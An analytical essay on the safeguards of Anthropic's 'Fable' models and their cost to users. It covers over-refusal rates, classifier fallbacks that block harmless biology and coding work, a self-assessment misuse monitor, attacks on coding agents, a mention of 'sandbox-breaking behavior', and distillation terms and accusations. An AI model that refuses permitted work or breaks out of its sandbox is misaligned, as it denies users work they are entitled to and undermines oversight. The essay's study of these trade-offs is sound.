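Anthropic published both in the September system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. It tested its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect only the model's trained behaviour. It tested each model through the API with no standing instructions, and again with the instructions it adds on the Claude website.

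| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled without harm | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, website | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, website | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5, website | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The two rows for Fable 5 show the trade-off. The website's instructions cut the share of harmful requests that it handled badly from about 3% to under 0.5%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from one in 10,000 to about 59 in 10,000. Caution explains only some over-refusal, because some models are also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, did worse than Fable 5 on both measures in both settings. On the website, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and handled harmful ones about equally well.

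Fable 5 refused at most 0.59% of the harmless requests in these tests. Even allowing for the different prompts, its own training is very unlikely to explain why it rejected an entire set of school biology questions in the MMLU test, which suggests that the classifiers blocked them.

A classifier that reports to human reviewers can make more mistakes than one that blocks requests, which has to be right immediately. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a verdict, the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and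 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so both could miss the same harmful conversations.

In the invented population above, with 1,000 harmful sessions in a million, the method's 1% false positive rate would lead it to wrongly flag 9,990 sessions while correctly flagging 780. Reviewers could work through such a list by starting with the highest scores. But if Anthropic used the same verdicts to block answers, it would interrupt about 13 harmless sessions for every harmful one it stopped.

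False positives can also reduce safety, because they send work to a weaker model. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on coding agents, described by paddo, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 on to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through the fallback model, and none came from Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was "slightly less aligned" than the same model without them, because the fallback models answered some requests that the stronger model would have refused. The test used deliberate attacks, which Anthropic intends to block heavily. But an ordinary coding task sent to Opus 4.8 by mistake also gets the weaker defences.

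### The August revision of the biology classifier

Anthropic made its first large reduction in fallbacks three weeks after Nadella spoke. Its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. The post does not connect the change with Nadella, and Anthropic had already promised in June to narrow the biology restriction.

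The company first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted content from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors should get more help with clinical questions.

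An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks for every 100 before, but the post doesn't give the original number as a share of biology questions or any other total. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5. Virologists may therefore have noticed much less improvement than students did. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

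Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish detection rates from before and after the change. The 85% fall in fallbacks is an improvement if the classifier has become better at telling vaccine questions from weapons questions, but some of the fall may have come from letting more weapons questions through.

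### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Programmers had to wait for an improvement until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes the company's estimate that Claude Code users would see "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. Anthropic also said the new safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. If a hypothetical programmer's chance of a fallback fell from 5% to 2% per session, the chance of at least one fallback over 20 sessions would fall from 64% to 33%.

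Part of the drop may come from a change in the rules. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for security holes, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do. It still bars the model from searching compiled programs, because it considers that more useful to attackers. The company also defined false positives here as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This definition excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, out of caution, although the user sees the same message. Anthropic had called such blocks false positives in its June and August posts, so its percentages may not all measure the same thing.

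Detection of harmful requests appears better documented for cybersecurity than for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test set of harmful cybersecurity requests, and the model held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could retry after each block. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that it removed many mistaken blocks without an obvious loss of protection. Fable 5.1 still blocked purely defensive coding more often than Opus 5 did. Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

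Fable 5.1's launch also produced the clearest evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards could interrupt unrelated work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and programming for graphics chips. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Some of the 5.1-point gap could be noise, since each score has a standard error of about two points, but Anthropic's explanation makes it unlikely that all of it is. Because the test used earlier safeguards, the result probably reflects what programmers had encountered over the summer more than how Fable 5.1 behaved as released.

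The blogger paddo also lists an 85% reduction in biology triggers among Fable 5.1's improvements. This looks like the August change reported again, since Anthropic gave the new model the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Kelly noted that in the week Fable 5.1 launched, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its own new model, Astra, might also slow or stop legitimate activity, including work with no evident connection to cybersecurity.

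Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and says it keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This reduction can't be combined with September's 60% to give a fall of 82% since the summer, because the September figure counts false positives in cybersecurity, while the November figure counts blocked requests, some of which the classifier may have been right to block.

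Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. He argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

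Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 early with a crude biology filter rather than delay it by weeks or months. In November it chose to hold new models back. If it uses the time to refine its filters, the next model may interrupt users less. The filters may also become stricter, because refining them can mean catching more misuse as well as making fewer mistakes. The pause applies to new models and does not by itself loosen the restrictions in Fable 5.2.

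### How well "random" fits

Nadella's description overstates how often most users are blocked. At launch, more than 19 in 20 sessions ran without any fallback, and Anthropic described the July increase in flags on harmless requests as slight. Programmers may have been blocked more often, but nobody has published a rate for them.

The claim that Fable 5's blocks are unpredictable is wrong about biology and probably right about code. A user who had three school biology questions rejected in a row, but no mathematics questions, could guess the rule, though it was a bad rule for students. A programmer whose formal proof or graphics code set off a cybersecurity filter would have had no such pattern to learn from.

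Settling the matter would require sampling harmless coding sessions from the first half of July and counting how many the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic could do this with its own traffic. Microsoft could have done it on a smaller scale with its engineers' sessions, and Nadella could then have cited a figure.

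## Should a creation tool control what is made with it?

More accurate safeguards would make Fable less annoying, but they would not answer Nadella's other objection. When he asked the Copilot engineers when they had last had "a creation tool that was so editorially controlled", he plainly expected them to think "never". He didn't spell out an argument. A reconstruction, which goes further than his words, might run like this:

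1. Fable is a creation tool.
2. Companies that make creation tools do not judge what people make with them.
3. Anthropic makes Fable and does judge what people make with it.
4. So Anthropic's controls make no sense.

If Fable is a creation tool and Anthropic judges its use, then it is not literally true that toolmakers don't judge how their tools are used. The claim must mean either that they normally don't or that they shouldn't. The first reading shows only that Anthropic is unusual, which doesn't make it unreasonable. On the second, the conclusion follows, but Nadella gives no reason in his published remarks why toolmakers shouldn't judge.

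The word "so" may mean that Nadella would accept a tool that blocked a few things and objects only to how much Fable blocks. That is a better complaint, because Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

### Tools that already refuse

Photoshop, the standard image editor, has refused to open detailed pictures of banknotes for more than twenty years. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, the company added the block at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which had commissioned the technology. CBCDG now has 36 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities. Colour photocopiers similarly stop when they detect a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their notes, according to Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006). Currency News reported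 that the contract for the central banks' detection technology runs to the end of 2029.

The CBCDG says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that counterfeiting costs society fairly little overall, and that the main victims are the people and shops that accept forged notes, because nobody reimburses them. It also says that manufacturers adopted the technology voluntarily.

Users found out about the Photoshop block in early 2004, and some objected much as Nadella did. "Artists don't like to be limited in what they can do with their tools," the president of a Photoshop users' group said in CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*. He wanted the government to deal with counterfeiting itself, without putting its powers into a commercial product. Adobe had kept quiet about the feature at the bankers' request, and the central banks would not explain how it worked in case counterfeiters defeated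 it. Anthropic later gave much the same reason for hiding one of Fable's safeguards. Among security experts, Bruce Schneier couldn't think of any ill effects from Adobe's decision, but Gene Spafford of Purdue University said the company should have told its customers prominently.

Photoshop's block seems to have rarely mistaken other images for banknotes. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, could not produce a false positive, and reported that Adobe had rejected earlier versions for having too many. But the block also stopped people who had done nothing wrong. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) reported that Photoshop blocked Jason Sheldon, a designer, even though he had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes. Adobe's support staff told him to ask the Bank for special notes that the software would accept,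 but the Bank had never heard of such notes.

The detector correctly identified Sheldon's scan as a banknote, but it could not take his letter into account. Security professionals have the same problem with Fable when a client hires them to attack its own network. A classifier could recognise the attack perfectly and still block someone authorised to carry it out.

Companies that make DNA to order also restrict their customers, checking orders for sequences from dangerous organisms to stop anyone from assembling a deadly virus from parts bought by post. The companies run these checks themselves, and the US government has published guidance on them since 2010. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA fragments that get past this screening, because an unrestricted model might weaken a safeguard that another industry relies on. The System Card doesn't cover how often the screening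 delays legitimate orders. A supplier has time to ask a customer about the laboratory and the purpose before shipping, whereas Fable's classifiers have to return a result during the conversation.

Microsoft restricts its own AI services too. Its customers must follow a code of conduct, and its Foundry service comes with filters and other controls. In the post announcing Fable 5's arrival on Foundry, Microsoft promoted a new setup tool for AI agents. Developers answer a few questions about an agent's users, data, tools and permitted actions, and the tool recommends and applies suitable controls. The developer makes many of the choices, and the controls mostly address harms the developer would worry about anyway, such as an agent mishandling company data. The post gives no error rate for these controls.

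Microsoft also takes some responsibility for what its own assistant produces. In February 2024 it investigated after Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die" (Bass, 2024). This is limited evidence against Nadella, who was talking about a tool that withholds something the user wants. The Copilot user presumably didn't want such an answer, so preventing it is closer to quality control than to editorial control.

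Toolmakers do sometimes judge what is made with their tools, but the banknote block is a poor precedent for Fable's restrictions as they stood in July. It covers one kind of image and almost never blocks anything else, and the public bodies responsible for the currency asked for it. Fable 5's biology filter covered most of the science and was Anthropic's own idea. Someone could consistently accept the banknote block and object to the biology filter.

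### When the tool supplies the skill

Someone who uses a word processor to write a plan for a cyberattack must already know how the attack works. A user who has only a goal can ask a capable language model for that knowledge, then have it do much of the work. Fable is therefore not a "creation tool" if the term means something that adds no expertise of its own.

The distinction between the two was already unclear in 2004. Richard Wall, the Bank of Canada's representative on the counterfeiting group, told CBS News that counterfeiting had moved from highly skilled people with elaborate equipment to people who "need to know how to use a PC". Photoshop made an engraver's skill unnecessary, though it didn't teach anyone how to engrave a printing plate. Specialists in AI risk call this kind of help "uplift". In its launch post, Anthropic used the term for help with serious harm that a malicious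 person could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine.

Anthropic tested whether an early version of Mythos 5, with its safety training removed, would help chemists plan new chemical weapons. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model, and three others had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, and they judged that it had made up for expertise they lacked. Their plans looked plausible on paper, but parts of the physics were untested and the model could not solve the problems of large-scale production. It also made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up.

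The trial had only ten participants, and a plan is far from a weapon. Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more, so it doesn't simply turn novices into experts. Still, the time savings could matter a great deal. Generalists with Mythos 5 beat specialists in the crop-disease exercise, which gave teams 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

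On this evidence, Anthropic resembles a consulting firm more than a maker of word processors, at least when somebody asks Fable for specialist help. Few people would accuse a chemistry consultancy of editorial control for turning down a client who wanted a nerve agent, but they might if it refused to explain photosynthesis.

Anthropic's definition of uplift therefore counts against some of its own blocks. Anyone can find the answer to "What is protein?" in a textbook or through a search engine, so blocking that question prevented no uplift and only made an early release easier. For someone drafting an email or tidying a spreadsheet, Fable is a creation tool in Nadella's sense, and Anthropic barely controls that work.

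### Harm to other people

Fable's limits on hacking and weapons are meant to protect people other than the user. If somebody uses Fable to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they never agreed to any terms of service. Paternalism means restricting people for their own benefit, so these limits aren't paternalistic, and the case for them doesn't depend on Anthropic knowing better than its users what is good for them. Even a competent adult with excellent judgement has no right to decide how much risk a stranger should bear.

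Restrictions can also hurt strangers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design by around ten times for its own protein specialists, and that one study produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. If those figures hold up elsewhere, withholding the same ability from most biologists delays treatments for people who are ill now. A company that can't use the best model to search its code for flaws may also leave its customers exposed for longer. These losses are harder to see than an attack because nobody can identify the patients who would have been treated sooner.

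The filters may also place the greatest burden on the wrong people. Anthropic widened its biology restrictions mainly out of concern about well-resourced groups, but its System Card says that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unrestricted model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic does not think such states are currently prioritizing this. If one did, the filters could inconvenience many students without stopping the most capable adversary.

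A restriction can still be worth having even if experts can get around it. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every broad bypass and wants to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Schneier similarly defended the banknote block because it stopped casual counterfeiters. The argument is stronger for hacking, where money might tempt many moderately skilled people, than for new biological weapons, which few groups could attempt at all.

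Another question is who should decide how a tool may be used. Anthropic is a private company that nobody elected, and its classifiers affect which subjects scientists can study with one of the best tools available. The Photoshop users' objection is stronger against Anthropic, because Adobe was at least doing what the central banks wanted.

Leaving the decision to the government has not gone smoothly either. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Microsoft's president six days before Nadella met with the engineers. Smith said officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and turned to export controls when it declined. He thought the government was right to act on what it believed was an urgent security risk, but called the broader policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

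Smith's and Nadella's views are compatible, since someone can want the government to assess powerful models and still find a vendor's filter absurd. But the government stepped in over a reported way around Fable's safeguards, so it probably wouldn't have left the same model on sale with no safeguards. In the summer of 2026, the realistic alternative to an "editorially controlled" Fable may have been a weaker model or a long wait.

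### Safety limits and competitive limits

Preventing harm to others justifies only limits that actually protect other people. A vendor can also restrict a product to protect its own sales or its lead over rivals, and it has a strong incentive to call such a restriction a safety measure. One rule can serve both purposes, so the question of which is the "real" one may have no answer. It is more useful to ask what the vendor gives up by imposing the rule, whether trustworthy outsiders can get an exemption, and whether the vendor follows the same rule itself.

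The cybersecurity limits do fairly well on these questions. They annoy paying customers in a huge market, and Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. Anthropic uses the unrestricted model internally, but it gains little from restricting others' access because finding software flaws isn't its main business. The biology limits look similar, although Anthropic's own drug-design work gives it slightly more to gain.

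The safeguard on frontier development does much worse. Few customers ask for help building the most advanced models, so Anthropic loses little revenue by withholding it, and those who do ask are often its competitors. Anthropic announced exemptions for security organisations and biologists but none for outside researchers who build large models, however careful they are. It also continues to use its own best model to develop the next one.

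Anthropic raised its worry about speeding up less careful developers in a February 2026 risk report, which the System Card quotes, so it didn't invent the worry to defend Fable. The worry is also coherent, because if advanced AI is dangerous, expert help in building it is dangerous too, just as expert help with a virus is. But the card calls these measures "competitive use safeguards" in one of its section headings.

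That phrase is limited evidence for critics, because it could simply mean safeguards against customers who use Claude to compete with Anthropic, which the company's terms already forbade. But a company that saw the measure purely as a defence against dangerous AI would probably have chosen a different name.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, drew the same distinction in Interconnects on launch day. He found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but intellectually consistent and within Anthropic's rights. He described the limit on AI development as market entrenchment, and argued that people outside the few leading laboratories help keep the technology safe by studying it. When Anthropic made the limit visible, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

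Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was more worried that the policy would weaken other people's arguments for AI safety. In a post quoted by Goldman, he said it gave new credibility to the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he is right, one self-serving limit makes it harder to defend the limits on weapons and hacking, because the public has to take the vendor's word for all of them.

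Lambert's distinction seems right, although "entrenchment" implies a motive that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm. The company may sincerely believe the world is safer if it stays ahead. But its rule slows its rivals, exempts Anthropic itself and offers no route for careful outsiders, and it would look the same if the belief were insincere. Anthropic could make its case much stronger by vetting outside AI researchers as it already vets security organisations.

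Which limit Nadella had run into could also matter to his complaint. As a competitor, he would have had good reason to suspect a motive other than safety if Anthropic had blocked large-scale model development. If the limit had interrupted a debugging session, he could fairly have complained about its accuracy but would have had little reason to suspect Anthropic of protecting its market.

### Vetting, customer settings and monitoring

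Anthropic could interrupt fewer people if it relied less on blocking, but each of the obvious alternatives has its own price.

The company could vet more users and lift the restrictions for those who pass. This would solve Jason Sheldon's problem, since his permission could be attached to his account. But vetting takes time, and it favours people with an institution behind them over students, freelancers and small start-ups. It also gives whoever does the vetting a good deal of power. Nolan reported that when officials pressed OpenAI to restrict early access to its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners, they did not disclose what made a partner trustworthy. A vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

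Customers could set the filters themselves, which is closest to what Nadella seems to want and to how Microsoft presents Foundry. This works well when a bad setting would hurt the customer. A bank has good reason to stop its chatbot from giving reckless financial advice, and it knows better than Anthropic what its staff need. But an attacker who rents the same model would switch the filter off. Customer-set filters therefore don't protect against misuse by the customer, which is what the limits on hacking and weapons are meant to prevent.

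Five weeks before Nadella ridiculed the restrictions, Microsoft used them as a selling point in its Foundry announcement. It told businesses that Fable 5 comes with "a clearer safety posture", and offered its own controls "beyond the model's built-in safeguards" rather than as a replacement for them.

Anthropic could instead answer more requests and look for misuse afterwards. Monitoring doesn't interrupt users, and it can catch an attack that someone has spread over many harmless-looking questions. But it comes too late if a single answer is enough to do the damage, because closing an account doesn't take back working attack code.

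Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the company has to keep what people write. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for at least 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

Microsoft had understandable reasons to limit its employees' use of Fable 5 over these rules, since their prompts may contain company and customer secrets. But Anthropic says it also needs the stored data to find and reduce false positives. If customers let it keep less data, it has to rely more on blocking requests as they arrive and has more trouble finding out which blocks were mistakes.

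## Distillation, and what Anthropic forbids

In his July essay, Nadella objected to limits on what customers may do with a model's answers, which are separate from the filters that limit what Fable 5 will write. He wanted Anthropic and its rivals to allow distillation, a routine way of making AI cheaper. Anthropic calls distillation an attack when other developers do it to Claude.

### Learning from a model's probabilities

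Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The most accurate AI systems then were very large models, or groups of models whose predictions engineers averaged, and both were often too slow and costly to offer to many users. The researchers first trained the big system, then a small model to imitate it. Researchers now usually call the big system the teacher and the small one the student.

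The student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, including those for wrong answers. A good teacher shown a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A human label of "BMW" contains no information about which things resemble each other.

To get these probabilities, the teacher computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and converts the scores with a formula called the softmax:

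pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for option i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. With three options whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the result is:

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

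At the higher temperature, option C's probability roughly doubles, so the student gets a stronger signal about how the teacher ranks the unlikely options. Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is:

Loss = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when p and q match and positive otherwise. The second term, the usual penalty for missing the correct answer y, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives y at temperature 1, written q′. The weight α balances the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second counted for much less than the first.

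They wrote the first term as a cross-entropy rather than a divergence. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so both train the student in the same way.

The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures. Suppose a student has logits of 1, 1 and 0, so it gives A and B equal probability. Its divergence from the teacher above is 0.120 at T = 1 but only 0.031 at T = 2, because flatter probabilities lie closer together. Multiplying by T², which is 4, brings the figure back to 0.124. Without this correction, raising the temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence on the student's training.

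The method worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the resulting bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The researchers tuned the correction on the test itself, which somewhat inflates the figure. Even so, the result shows that a teacher's probabilities can pass on abilities that the training examples don't appear to contain.

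In speech recognition, the researchers distilled ten models of equal size into a single model of that size. On short slices of sound, the new model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten.

### Learning from text alone

Someone outside Anthropic who wants to distil Claude has much less to work with, because a customer sees only text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks one. If A, B and C in the table were possible next words, the customer would usually see A but would not learn that its probability was 0.67.

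The usual method is therefore to collect a large number of prompts, save the teacher's answers, and train the student to predict each answer one token at a time:

Loss = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigned to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the answer. If the student assigned that token a probability of 0.42, the token adds 0.87 to the loss. At 0.9, it would add only 0.11.

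Each answer carries less information than the full probabilities, so the student needs more answers. The customer can recover some of what is missing by asking the same question many times, since about 67 of every 100 replies would choose A. Training on text also works when the two models have different vocabularies or internal designs, whereas directly matching probabilities requires them to choose from the same list of options.

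The most valuable text is a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. If a teacher model is asked for 17 × 24, it might reply only "408", which gives the student model a single target without showing the method. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408, each step becomes a target, and the student can use the same steps on other multiplication problems. The difference matters even more for a long programming task, because the finished code doesn't show the mistakes the model made along the way or how it noticed them.

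Anthropic withholds Claude's reasoning steps from developers who use its API. The API returns the steps as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's software passes back with the next message. Developers can read a summary instead.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and grading

People often use "distillation" loosely for several related practices.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on letters is distilling if Claude wrote them, but not if its own doctors did. The training procedure can be the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at the code could not tell which had happened.

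Synthetic data is training material that a computer produced. Distillation from text uses synthetic data, but a developer could also have a model invent arithmetic problems and use a calculator to work out the answers. A student model trained on these problems and answers would learn arithmetic from the calculator and take only the choice of problems from the other model.

A model can also act as a grader. The student writes an answer, Claude scores it, and the training process pushes the student towards answers that score well. The student learns Claude's judgement of what a good answer is without ever seeing an answer by Claude. A company that uses such scores only to choose between two products is not training a model.

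AI developers also distil their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the February post in which Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, calls this routine and describes distillation in general as "widely used and legitimate". It counts grading as part of the misuse, along with using Claude to generate practice tasks for another model. Anthropic therefore objects to competitors training on its model without permission, by any of these methods.

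### What customers may do with Claude's answers

Anthropic gives customers the rights to Claude's outputs but restricts how they may use them. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) assigns users any rights Anthropic has in the outputs, provided they comply with the terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a similar assignment to business customers. A customer can therefore own an output and still break the contract by training a model on it.

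Four documents deal with training, and they don't use the same wording.

| Document | Who it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms | Businesses and developers | Building competing products, including training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves |
| Consumer Terms | Individual users | Developing competing products, "including" developing or training any AI models |
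| Usage Policy | All users | Training any AI model on outputs without prior authorisation |
| Help article on outputs | Customers | Training models that compete with Anthropic's; lists some narrow tools as allowed |

The Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, forbid using the service to build a "competing" product by any means. Anthropic uses the same wording in its terms for schools. The ban therefore covers much more than distillation. An engineer who has Claude debug the code of a rival chatbot appears to break it, even if none of Claude's answers are used to train the chatbot.

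Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, and gives "model distillation" as an example. It omits the word "competing", so, read literally, the ban covers training a spam filter. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, four months after Nadella's essay.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help article online in July, is the most useful guidance for an ordinary company. It lists tools that customers may train with Claude's outputs, including ones that categorise content, summarise documents, extract information or detect anomalies. It rules out general-purpose chatbots and "models designed for open-ended text generation".

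So a bank could probably use labels written by Claude to train a small internal model that sorts compliance questions by topic. It would still have reason to ask Anthropic first, because the help article also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", and the labels would be training targets. Anthropic presumably meant this to cover only models that imitate Claude more generally, since otherwise its list of permitted tools would make little sense. The article could also count as the authorisation that the Usage Policy requires, but a careful lawyer would want something firmer.

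If the bank wanted a model that answered those questions in full sentences, it would probably need written permission, because writing such answers looks like open-ended text generation. The bank wouldn't be selling the model, but it would be replacing a service it now buys from Anthropic, and the help article doesn't explain whether that counts as competing. Training a model on the answers to its own questions is the kind of use Nadella wanted companies to keep. The published terms allow some of what he asked for, but not training a model that would let a customer stop paying for Claude.

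Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make one further exception to the ban on training, for customers who fine-tune a model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning services, as long as they train only for use within those services. A company can get a customised model this way, but apparently not one it could run without Anthropic.

### The contract and the classifier

Anthropic can enforce the contract by warning a customer, slowing or limiting their access, or closing the account. Fable 5's distillation classifier checks only requests as they arrive, so it wouldn't catch a company that saved Claude's replies to ordinary business questions and trained a chatbot on them a year later.

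A developer can also trigger a safeguard without intending to train a model. At launch, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described one restricted area as attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. By November, Anthropic was describing it as any request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. Its examples include a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it replies. Many developers add such a field simply to check the model's work.

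Anthropic now recommends no fallback model for these requests, so unless developers have named one, the refusal stands and they have to reword the prompt. They may still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. Anthropic also charges for these refusals. At launch, it did not charge if a request was blocked before the model had written anything. It says the charge discourages people from probing the safeguards on a large scale, and that it measures few false positives in this area.

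The frontier-development classifier enforces the contract directly, and Anthropic's documentation cites the commercial terms as the reason for it. But the classifier screens for requests for help building models, not for distillation.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so by its account the three had broken its regional rules as well as its ban on training competing models.

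| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

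DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest but may have been the most carefully designed. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This would have produced reasoning traces even though Claude's real ones were hidden. DeepSeek also asked Claude how to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

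Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, MiniMax thought the new model's answers were much more valuable than the previous model's.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment and account data, the timing of requests and, in some cases, reports from unnamed industry partners. It was highly confident in all three attributions and said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The post includes no reply from any of the developers.

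Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it only described the evidence. The post contains no logs or list of accounts, and its one sample prompt is an approximation. For its attributions, Anthropic matched account records against MiniMax's product roadmap and the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Anyone can look up the roadmap and profiles, but only Anthropic and the developers can see the account records.

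Anthropic has a good reason not to publish such records, since they would help future distillers hide. It also stood to gain from the accusations, which it used in the same post to argue for tighter export controls on the Chinese companies it competes with. Still, few companies would invent tens of thousands of accounts and attribute them to named rivals, and the partners Anthropic had consulted could have contradicted it. It seems safe to accept that the traffic existed, and Anthropic probably identified the people behind it correctly. The post gives no measurements to support its claims about how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

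### The letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, in its letter to Senators Scott and Warren dated 10 June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic sent the letter to the Senate banking committee. The letter became public two weeks later.

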